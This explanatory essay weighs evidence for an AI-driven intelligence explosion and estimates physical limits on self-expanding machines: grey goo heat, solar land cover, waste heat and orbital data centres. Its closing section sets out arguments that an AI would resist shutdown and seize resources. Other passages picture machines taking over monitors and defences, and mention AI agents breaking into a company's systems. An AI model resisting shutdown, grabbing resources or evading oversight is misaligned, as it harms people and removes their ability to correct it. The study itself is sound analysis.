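Good evidence for an intelligence explosion would show that AI was doing most of the research, that each generation of AI sped up research by more than the one before, and that the acceleration would continue even if the company developing it stopped hiring people and buying chips. Without evidence of the third condition, progress might be faster only because the company was spending more.

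In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if it needs no extra people or chips. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it differently, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026). Musk and others use it for any feedback from AI models to better models, which began long ago. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that improves itself with no human help, which doesn't exist yet.

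### How much of the research AI does

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* relies on them heavily. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic says Claude "leads" this work, and notes that it used its own models to rate it.

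The code figure measures the share of text that AI wrote. An AI can write 80 percent of a program while people spend most of their day deciding what the program should do and finding out why it doesn't work. The 26 percent figure is more informative because it covers research as a whole, but outsiders can't check how the models rated borderline cases.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. The trade site Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to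 different degrees depending on the task", which could mean anything from a quick question to a whole experiment.

AI systems can now do some research tasks that take experts hours or days, while in 2023 they could manage only tasks that take seconds. They do best where a computer can score the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but often fail at complex debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, drawn from the company's own research, that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

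Whether AI can do a whole piece of research is less clear. One automated system generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in how AI chooses ideas and carries them out. Judging what a result means may still be harder to automate than programming, where Anthropic's figures are highest.

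### Why 26 percent of the work gives at most a 35 percent speed-up

Suppose AI does a share s of the work instantly and at no cost, and people do the rest no faster than before. A project that took 100 days now takes 100 × (1 − s) days, so the speed-up is:

1 / (1 − s)

If s is 0.26, the project takes 74 days and the speed-up is about 1.35. The same formula gives a speed-up of 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90 percent and 100 when it does 99 percent.

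If AI writes 80 percent of the code, research speeds up by less than a factor of 5, because writing code is only part of the work. If coding used to take 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI now does 80 percent of it, the researcher saves 24 percent of the total time and works about 1.3 times as fast.

Research keeps accelerating only if AI's share of the work keeps growing. If that share stays at 26 percent, research stays 1.35 times as fast as it used to be. The share grew quickly between March and August, and by this formula that growth would have made research about a third faster.

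Later increases in automation matter much more than early ones. Going from 1 to 26 percent of tasks automated raises the speed from 1.01 to 1.35, while going from 74 to 99 percent raises it from about 4 to 100. So a modest speed-up today is weak evidence that it will stay modest, but most of the gain depends on automating the last and probably hardest tasks.

The real speed-up from Anthropic's 26 percent could be well below 1.35. Suppose a laboratory's staff finish 74 tasks a week, and the laboratory then buys an AI that does another 26, all small experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. The AI now does 26 percent of the work, but the staff are no faster. But the formula also assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. If some of the extra experiments lead to discoveries, or the AI does its share better than people did, progress could rise by more than the formula allows.

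Surveys give higher numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document that puts the gain at roughly 4 times. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. People may overrate how much a tool helps them, and more code isn't always better.

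Even if the fourfold gain for researchers is accurate, research would not be four times as fast, because it also needs chips for experiments. An older estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. In the economists' model, if a company spends efficiently, each input contributes to research effort in proportion to its share of the budget. As a rough guide, a fourfold gain for researchers would therefore multiply total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

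### The warning by Hinton, Bengio and others

On September 28, 2026, 22 researchers warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern deep learning, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wrote in a personal capacity.

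Alan Chan and his 21 co-authors define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They write that the gains from automation have "not yet reached the threshold", though newer systems are probably getting close. They also say that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months by itself by mid-2028. These extrapolations rely on METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, so they share the weaknesses that the AI Futures Project found in its own forecasts.

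The seniority of the 22 authors shows that people close to the work take the danger seriously. Their seniority adds less to the evidence, because several of them are assessing figures they helped produce. Clark co-wrote the Anthropic report that gives the 80 percent figure, and Eth and Davidson made some of the estimates of returns to AI research.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large a research workforce a company could run once AI matched expert researchers. OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a task that could take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by the tokens used per task gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ a few thousand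 researchers.

The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would use no more computing power than today's systems do. It also assigns the chips that now serve customers to research, so a company would have to stop offering its product to run the full number of AI researchers. But 2 million would still be hundreds of times the present workforce. The larger uncertainty is whether so many researchers could find useful work, which is Trammell's objection.

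Chan and colleagues next estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, and that each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take 17 months, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is now.

The model starts to break down before it reaches that point. If the doublings continued in the same way, software would become infinitely efficient within 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold mark. The ninth doubling takes only 15 days, while a large training run can now take three months or more. Ord showed that this kind of growth requires ever shorter rounds of improvement, and the calculation doesn't explain how the rounds could keep getting shorter. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that companies might improve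 one model repeatedly after its main training run instead of starting again each time. They say nobody knows how much that would help.

The estimate also depends on the returns to research, where the threshold for acceleration is 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent ranges extend well below 1, one of them to 0.38. Like Eth and Davidson's figures, all three estimates may be too high for a company whose computing power has stopped growing.

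### What could hold the research back

A shortage of chips for experiments might stop an explosion. Suppose a convincing test of a new method takes a hundredth of the computing power of the main training run, and a company uses half of its chips for that run. With the other half, it can run only a hundred tests at a time, whether it has a thousand researchers or ten million. Better algorithms don't remove the limit if the company uses them to train a stronger model, because a convincing test then needs a stronger model too.

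Chan and colleagues accept that a software explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow with the main training run, but nobody knows whether they do. Researchers can already learn something about large models by extrapolating from very small ones, and automated research might improve those methods. But some of the most valuable discoveries help little at small scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones when it isn't.

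Training data could run short as well. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that work. This method suits AI research quite well, because a computer can measure whether a change made training cheaper, but it suits biology much less, where someone has to carry out the experiment.

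This difference could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. AI might become very good at making algorithms efficient without getting much better at medicine, management or politics. By measures of AI research, this would look like an intelligence explosion, but the machines might still be unable to run an economy or defeat an army.

An acceleration could also be real but short. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. It might cut that step's cost to $25 million, then $5 million, then almost nothing, and each improvement would look impressive. But the total could never fall below $50 million, so training would become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think short accelerations like this are likely, because AI will almost certainly help with some parts of training more than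 others.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the strength of the whole loop as it is now, while people still do much of the work. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
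- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the company adds more.

They set the first number at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year. At that value, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to that score, so AI could supply the extra research effort by itself if each point made research about 15 percent more productive.

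Reports from AI engineers suggest that each point has added only about 9 percent to research effort since coding agents came into use. At that rate, 4.5 points multiply research effort by about 1.5 rather than 2, and the company has to make up the difference by hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

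The gap between 9 and 15 percent is small compared with the errors in the inputs. Published estimates of algorithmic improvement range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the loop is already strong enough. If algorithms improve threefold a year but research effort has been growing fivefold, the threshold rises to more than 22 percent. This is also possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The METR note describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

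In September Naam also concluded that the loop did not yet sustain itself. He calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger, while on the figures of Cunningham and colleagues it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. A tenfold shortfall is much more reassuring than a twofold one, but neither of these autumn 2026 calculations is precise enough to rule out the other.

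These results don't contradict the 17-month estimate, which describes what might happen after AI has taken over all the research. Today's feedback is weaker partly because people still do most of the work. A single reading of 9 percent doesn't show how the feedback would change as people do less.

Companies could easily reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the staff alone would hardly help, millions of automated researchers wouldn't help much either.

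### Whether progress has already sped up

The most direct test is the pace of progress itself, and the evidence on it conflicts. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. The later METR report that helped persuade Christiano estimated that the company's pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled. Both could be right if the acceleration was narrow, with models improving faster on tasks with clear answers but not on others. The doubling also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's spending on computing power grew even faster.

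Naam also looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and judged them to be flat. If AI were already getting rapidly better at research, these results should improve before the wider economy shows any effect. But scores can stay flat because the remaining tasks are unusually hard, then rise quickly once a model learns whatever those tasks have in common.

El Louadi proposed a different test in late 2025. If AI were taking over its own improvement, each further gain should need less human effort and computing power. Companies were instead spending more on both. This shows that progress up to then depended heavily on outside inputs, but not that it would stop without them, because a company in a race will buy more chips even if each chip has become more productive. He also noted that humans had devised every major new design between 2023 and 2025, but his data end before most of the automation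 that Anthropic describes.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that AI systems can improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the result, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that help to train the language model it runs on. He compares self-improving AI with attempts to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but reactions that work separately can fail together, and nobody has produced a system that keeps itself going. He doubts that a machine optimising a goal that people have set could invent something like calculus, because no score existed that would have led to it.

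His comparison is a good reason not to add up separate successes and call the sum an explosion. But unlike a cell, which has to survive without chemists, an AI company can keep its staff. The economists' condition would be met if a fixed number of people kept setting goals and fixing breakdowns while AI sped up everything in between. An explosion also wouldn't need a discovery as original as calculus if improvements to existing methods went far enough.

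A slowdown wouldn't settle whether an intelligence explosion has begun either. Stan reports that OpenAI has paused training of its most capable models, so slower progress there in late 2026 might reflect caution rather than weak feedback.

### If research speeds up and the rest of the world does not

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that faster progress in the laboratories would matter less than most people in this debate assume. They expect adoption and institutions to set the pace of change even if AI capabilities jump. A hospital can't use a new system until someone has tested it, insured it and trained the staff, and a better model does little to shorten that process. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and the work itself before they gained much.

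*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that the bottlenecks slowing AI progress are "structural, not incidental", so they would remain even if model development became much faster. Deployment complicates matters further, because AI companies also want people to adopt their systems and governments to permit them.

The usual reply is that AI research needs hardly any of this. The work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own methods better than any customer's. They also use new systems internally before releasing them. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside AI companies before hospitals had changed their procedures. Chan and colleagues add that a state might use it to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which would require adoption only by that state's army.

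Some dangers from AI don't depend on people adopting it. Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that designs both viruses and vaccines. A virus would spread from person to person by itself, while a vaccine would have to be manufactured, delivered and injected into millions of people. Slow institutions would therefore delay the defence much more than the attack.

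Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for the economy and the physical world. Chan and colleagues themselves accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. A country could also have an intelligence explosion and still take years to decide whether AI may read X-rays without a doctor. The argument is weaker for the transfer of power, because an AI system could break into computers or advise a general before the average firm had reorganised.

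## How much of the Earth self-expanding machines could cover

Even superhuman AI would need energy, materials and time to cover the Earth with machines. Microscopic machines could copy themselves by feeding on living things, or robots could build factories, power plants and data centres that produce more of the same. Either process could grow exponentially at first, but sunlight, construction time and the planet's ability to shed heat would limit the growth. People can estimate those limits without knowing how the machines think.

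### Grey goo

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* contains the first famous warning about machines that could consume the living world. It describes "assemblers", tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule and can copy themselves. Drexler feared that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People who followed nanotechnology came to call this the grey goo problem.

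In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first detailed estimate of how fast self-expanding machines could cover the Earth. His estimate starts from the total mass of living things, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. About 23 percent of that is carbon, which the machines would use as building material, and they would also get their energy from living matter. Rock would be far less useful to them, because most of it contains little carbon and hardly any usable energy.

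Freitas estimates that the simplest machine of this kind would need about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If its descendants multiplied unchecked, they would use up all the carbon in living things in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

The machines would also have to travel. If they drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second from a single starting point, they would need about 30 days to reach the whole planet. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours. Shortages of particular elements could also slow their replication. Existing designs contain so much sulphur that waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long. A determined designer could overcome both obstacles by using more release sites and different materials.

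### Why faster spread runs hotter

Heat is much harder to get around. The machines would give off heat as they copied themselves, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. It radiates more only if it gets hotter. Freitas uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the power P that a sphere of radius R radiates at absolute temperature T:

P = 4πR²εσT⁴

Here ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the Earth at about 8 °C. If the planet warms by 4 °C, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, so that is the most heat the machines can give off without warming it further.

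Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of machines releases 100 million joules, so converting all living matter would release 5 × 10²³ joules. Releasing that energy at 10¹⁶ watts would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, close to his figure of 20 months. This estimate doesn't depend on how fast a single machine can copy itself. Machines that could copy themselves in 100 seconds would still have to be idle for most of the 20 months while the planet cooled.

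If the machines copy themselves faster, the planet gets hotter. The table shows how long the last and largest round of copying would take, first using Freitas's figure for the energy copying uses and then using a figure a thousand times lower.

| Warming | Average temperature | Last round at 100 million joules per kg | Last round at 0.1 million joules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 12 °C | about 20 months | 14 hours |
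| 19 °C | 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 39 °C | 47 °C | 6 to 7 weeks | about an hour |
| 92 °C | 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The machines would boil and then burn their own food at temperatures much above 100 °C. Freitas concludes that people could detect a fast attack by its heat and would have time to respond to a slow one. He thinks satellites could detect a warming of about 4 °C.

His conclusion depends heavily on how much energy the machines need to replicate. Drexler had calculated that some future chemistry might need only 0.1 million joules per kilogram, in which case even the coolest scenario in the table would be over within a day or so. But nobody knows how to design such machines, and even after billions of years of evolution, plants use about 38 million joules to fix each kilogram of carbon.

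Early warning also helps only if someone can act on it. Freitas relies on authorities that watch the planet constantly and have swarms of defensive robots ready. One threat he considers is "grey dust", airborne machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon from the air. A single machine could multiply enough to black out the sky in two days. The sky would go from 1 percent dimmer to dark in only three and a half hours, while his defence, a fleet of tiny robots with nets, would take about 24 hours to sweep the whole atmosphere. Sensitive dust monitors might raise the alarm much earlier, but after an AI takeover the machines would presumably control both the monitors and the nets.

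An attacker might also want to kill living things without turning them into machines. Freitas thinks the best strategy would be for the machines to multiply quietly up to some critical number, then stop copying themselves and start destroying life. Such an attack could give off much less heat, so he proposes that defenders sample soil, water and living cells directly.

### Why nobody needs to build it

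Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that the idea of grey goo had set back rational debate about nanotechnology and drawn attention away from more serious issues, including strategic competition. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need machines that copy themselves. A fixed factory supplied with prepared chemicals would be simpler and more efficient, and it could not move around, live off natural materials or evolve.

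Someone would therefore have to build a forest-consuming machine deliberately. It would need to move, find raw material and break down thousands of different substances, and manufacturers need none of these abilities. Freitas also thought such machines were highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about the weapons that people could make in ordinary molecular factories.

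This covers accidents but not deliberate designs. A superintelligence might find the engineering easier than people do, but it would probably have better options. If it wanted more computers, it could build them in factories, whereas grey goo would turn the planet into microscopic self-copying machines. Nobody has built a molecular factory or a self-copying machine of this kind in the forty years since Drexler's warning.

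### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion could start with machines that already exist. Musk told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing, is an "infinite money glitch" because the robots can make more robots.

Forethought's 2025 analysis of the industrial explosion has three stages, which Davidson and MacAskill also discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

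- AI directs human workers, telling each of them what to do as a very good expert would. Forethought estimated that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers. With roughly today's physical technology, the robots and factories together could double about once a year.
- Molecular manufacturing replaces ordinary factories, and the machines could eventually double in days or weeks, as small organisms do.

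Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, independently finds a rate similar to the yearly doubling in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using standard data on American industry. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce its own equipment if labour cost nothing.

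How fast the economy can grow depends mainly on how much equipment it needs for each dollar it produces. Suppose its machines and buildings are worth three years of output. If it spends everything it makes on more of them, it grows by a third each year and doubles in about 2.4 years. To double in one year, its machines and buildings must be worth only one year of output. That is plausible for an economy that consists mostly of factories running day and night, without houses, shops or offices. Binder also told Forethought that a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. If output doubles every year, the economy grows 32-fold in a building's first five years, so it hardly matters whether the building lasts for fifty.

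Construction time could slow this expansion considerably. Suppose every factory makes the equipment for one new factory each year. If the new factories start work immediately, their number doubles every year. If each new factory first takes two years to build, the number doubles every 1.8 years. This is Ord's generation time again, and better software can shorten it only so far, because concrete takes time to set and steel takes time to move.

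Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that machines would not keep copying themselves indefinitely, because they also wear out or do other work. If the economy that doubles every year put half of its output into running data centres instead of building factories, it would grow by 50 percent a year and take 1.7 years to double.

Energy limits how fast a solar-powered economy could grow, however well it is planned. If panels weigh 10 kilograms per square metre and take 100 million joules per kilogram to make, each square metre takes a billion joules. If it supplies 40 watts on average, it needs almost ten months to produce the energy for another square metre. An economy powered by such panels could not double every week. With panels a hundred times lighter, the time would fall to about three days, which is one reason Forethought's fastest stage depends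 on molecular manufacturing.

Robot production today is far behind all of these figures. Epoch AI finds that production across all categories doubles about every three years and cannot grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times present output, but the million a month in AI 2027 is 24 times that limit. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond, so the current limit is better evidence about the first few years of an industrial explosion than about all of it.

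### Covering the land with panels

Two well-known leaders in AI have said that machines might cover much of the planet. One of them, Sam Altman, guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time" in episode 599 of Theo Von's podcast (This Past Weekend, *#599*, 2025), released on July 23, 2025. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported on the interview the next day. Altman had been describing a huge data centre in Texas, which reminded Von of planets in science-fiction films. After making his guess, Altman immediately added that he didn't know, because people might put data centres in space instead, perhaps in a Dyson sphere, a vast shell or swarm of machines that collects a star's light. The guess was offhand, made in a long and jokey conversation, but he also said that the world needs far more processing power and that building on Earth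 was likely in the short term.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, went further. In interviews filmed for *iHuman*, a documentary released in 2019, he said it was pretty likely that solar panels and data centres would cover the entire surface of the Earth. Many people know the interviews from The Guardian's short film *Ilya* (2023), but he made the remark before ChatGPT was released and before the recent boom in data-centre construction.

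The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which works out to an average of about 55 gigawatts.

Solar panels on all the world's land could supply an average of about 40 watts per square metre over day and night. This figure follows from Freitas's assumptions for rock-eating "grey lichens", machines that receive 400 watts of visible sunlight per square metre for eight hours a day and turn 30 percent of it into useful power. Ordinary panels would supply about the same, since land receives an average of about 180 watts per square metre and a good panel converts about 22 percent of it. The world has 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so the total is about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, which is roughly 108,000 times what data centres use today, or 16.7 doublings.

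| Doublings from 2025 | Year at one doubling a year | Year at 17 percent growth | Share of land under panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2025 | 2025 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 2035 | 2069 | 1% |
| 13 | 2038 | 2082 | 8% |
| 15 | 2040 | 2091 | 30% |
| 16.7 | 2042 | 2099 | 100% |

The third column uses the growth rate of data centre electricity use from 2024 to 2025, about 17 percent a year, which doubles use every 4.4 years. In the fast case, panels for data centres cover 1 percent of the land after ten years and all of it less than seven years later.

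Solar panels would take up far more land than the data centres they power. A one-gigawatt data centre might occupy 4 square kilometres but would need 25 square kilometres of panels supplying 40 watts per square metre. Real solar farms leave gaps between the rows and often supply closer to 10 watts per square metre of land. With that output, the land would run out about two doublings earlier, and the machines would have only a quarter as much power by then.

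An industrial explosion would power mines, steelworks and robots as well as data centres, so its starting point could be humanity's total energy use, about 20 trillion watts. From there, covering all land with solar panels would take only about eight doublings. But growth couldn't begin at the full rate tomorrow, because fully automated factories don't exist.

The number of doublings follows from fairly solid measurements, but nobody knows whether the growth could last that long. In 2025, 17 percent growth added 70 terawatt-hours of demand, which the world's grids could manage, but by the late 2090s the same rate would add about forty times humanity's present energy use every year. Demand might also stop rising, because chips do more work per watt with each generation and AI could become vastly more capable without using more land. Nor can we infer from the amount of available power whether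 those in charge, human or machine, would want to use it all.

### What the panels would be made of

The world now makes roughly 3,000 square kilometres of solar panels a year. At that rate, covering all land would take about 50,000 years. If production doubled every year instead, it would take about 16 years, so the time needed depends mainly on whether that growth could continue.

Some materials would run out quickly. Solar cells use silver to collect current, about 10 tonnes for every gigawatt of panels. Covering all land with panels would take more than 300 million tonnes, around 500 times the world's known reserves. Manufacturers would have to switch to copper or aluminium long before then, and some already use copper.

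Most of a panel, however, is made of very common elements. Glass is mainly silicon and oxygen, which together make up about three-quarters of the Earth's crust by weight, and aluminium, used for the frames, makes up another 8 percent. This supports Binder's view that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. When one element is in short supply, engineers have to redesign the product, which takes time. That delay would matter much more to an economy that doubled every year, because it could miss two doublings during a two-year search for a substitute.

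### When waste heat becomes the limit

Altman answered Von's worries about the environment by pointing to nuclear fusion, which joins small atoms to release energy and gives off no carbon dioxide. Fusion plants would need far less land than solar panels. But nearly all the energy that machines use eventually becomes heat, and fusion would add heat that the Earth would not otherwise receive.

After reflecting about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Suppose machines release 1 percent of that, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, from fusion or another non-solar source. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a 1 percent rise in power needs only a quarter of a percent rise in temperature. The Earth radiates to space at an average of about 255 degrees above absolute zero, so:

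255 × 0.01 / 4 ≈ 0.6 °C

Feedbacks such as extra water vapour and melting ice would increase this warming. The machines would add about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by around 3 °C, so the machines' heat might eventually warm it by about 1.8 °C.

Data centres' power use would have to double 14.4 times from today to reach that level. At one doubling a year, this would happen around 2039, and at 17 percent growth a year, around 2089. It would actually happen somewhat earlier, because power plants also release waste heat when they make electricity. If a fusion plant turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity, the planet would have to shed 2.5 watts of heat for every watt that reached the data centre.

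With fusion, people would feel the heat long before they ran out of land. If a gigawatt data centre and its power plant occupied 4 square kilometres, data centres using 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would cover about 3 percent of the land. By the time fusion supplied as much power as solar panels on all land could, the warming would be about 3 °C before feedbacks. Two more doublings of fusion power would raise it to about 12 °C. The oceans would delay the warming because they take decades to warm fully. In an economy that doubled every year, the machines might therefore add far more heat before anyone felt the warming from earlier releases.

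Solar panels differ because the sunlight they use would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. A panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat in a computer, so the total heat stays about the same. But panels on bright ground add heat because they reflect less sunlight than the ground did. Suppose a square metre of desert receives 250 watts on average and reflects 35 percent of it, while a panel reflects 10 percent. The panel absorbs about 60 watts more than the sand and supplies about 50 watts of electricity, so it adds slightly more than one watt of heat for each watt of power. Over dark forest or sea it would add almost none, though clearing the forest would release the carbon in the trees.

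A solar-powered industry on Earth would therefore run out of land, while a fusion-powered one would be limited by how fast the planet can shed heat. Freitas's grey goo would also reach the heat limit, because it would release within months the energy that plants had stored over many years.

### Moving the machines to orbit

Data centres in orbit could avoid both limits. Musk, who would profit from launching them through his company SpaceX, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" within 36 months, perhaps 30. He argued mainly that a solar panel in orbit would produce several times as much power as one on the ground and need few batteries, because it can stay in sunlight almost all the time and no clouds or air block the light. He also thought it would be hard to expand the power supply fast enough on Earth.

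The physics supports part of his case. In space near the Earth, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, more than seven times the average on land. Getting rid of heat without air or water is less of a problem than people often think. An ideal flat radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1,400 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a gigawatt data centre would need about 0.7 square kilometres of radiator and more than four times that area of solar panels.

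The cost of building data centres in orbit is uncertain. Philip Johnston, who runs Starcloud, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that space will get cheaper with every additional unit until "it just makes zero sense to continue building things on Earth". He expects companies to spend close to a trillion dollars a year on orbital data centres within ten years. Starcloud sells them, and so far it has shown that a small satellite can run an AI chip in orbit, which is little evidence of what a large data centre would cost. Forethought lists problems that could keep the price high or make the plan too risky, including repairs, attacks on satellites and chains of collisions that fill an orbit with debris.

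To replace everything that panels on land could supply, panels in orbit would have to cover about 20 million square kilometres, an area larger than Russia. Even if they weighed only a kilogram per square metre, launching them would take 200 million rocket flights carrying 100 tonnes each, or about 55,000 a day for ten years. Growth on that scale would require factories that make panels from lunar or asteroid material, and the first of those factories and the rockets carrying them would have to come from Earth.

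## Whether machines in control would leave the Earth habitable for humans

Machines able to cover the land with solar panels or overheat the planet could also stop early or build elsewhere, depending on their goals. But several researchers have argued that machines would strip the Earth whatever their goals, unless those goals included keeping people alive.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to take more

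The argument began with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who claimed in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in a 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it could not play while off. It would also try to get more space, time, matter and usable energy, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a piece on his website, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that belong to others.

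In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called this pattern instrumental convergence. He also argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence might want only to calculate digits of pi. It might harm people without bearing them a grudge, because they could get in its way and their bodies and land are made of useful matter. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use material from other stars to defend that planet and to build computers that plan how to run it.

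Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the argument into a mathematical model. An AI acts in several regions of the universe and can spend what it gains in one region on its aims in another. People live in one of the regions. Let U₀ be the best result the AI can get elsewhere without using anything from the human region, U₁ the result it can get with those resources, and D the most that events in the human region could matter to it. If collecting the resources pays for itself, the AI will take them whenever:

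U₁ − U₀ > D

For an AI that is indifferent to people, D is zero and any gain is enough, even if other regions hold far more energy, as long as the human region adds something to the total. But the theorem shows only that the AI would take something, which might be just enough desert for a few solar panels. The more alarming result comes from a toy universe in which the AI can burn anything for energy. There, it burns practically everything in a region it doesn't care about.

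Each square metre of land holds roughly 100 million joules in living matter and receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Burning the whole biosphere would therefore yield only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, so the land would be worth much more to the machines for collecting sunlight than the forests on it would be as fuel.

### Goals that can run out

All this assumes an AI that weighs the consequences of its actions and picks whatever serves its goals best. Omohundro thought competition and self-improvement would push every advanced system toward this, because a system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. One that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that seldom meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them.

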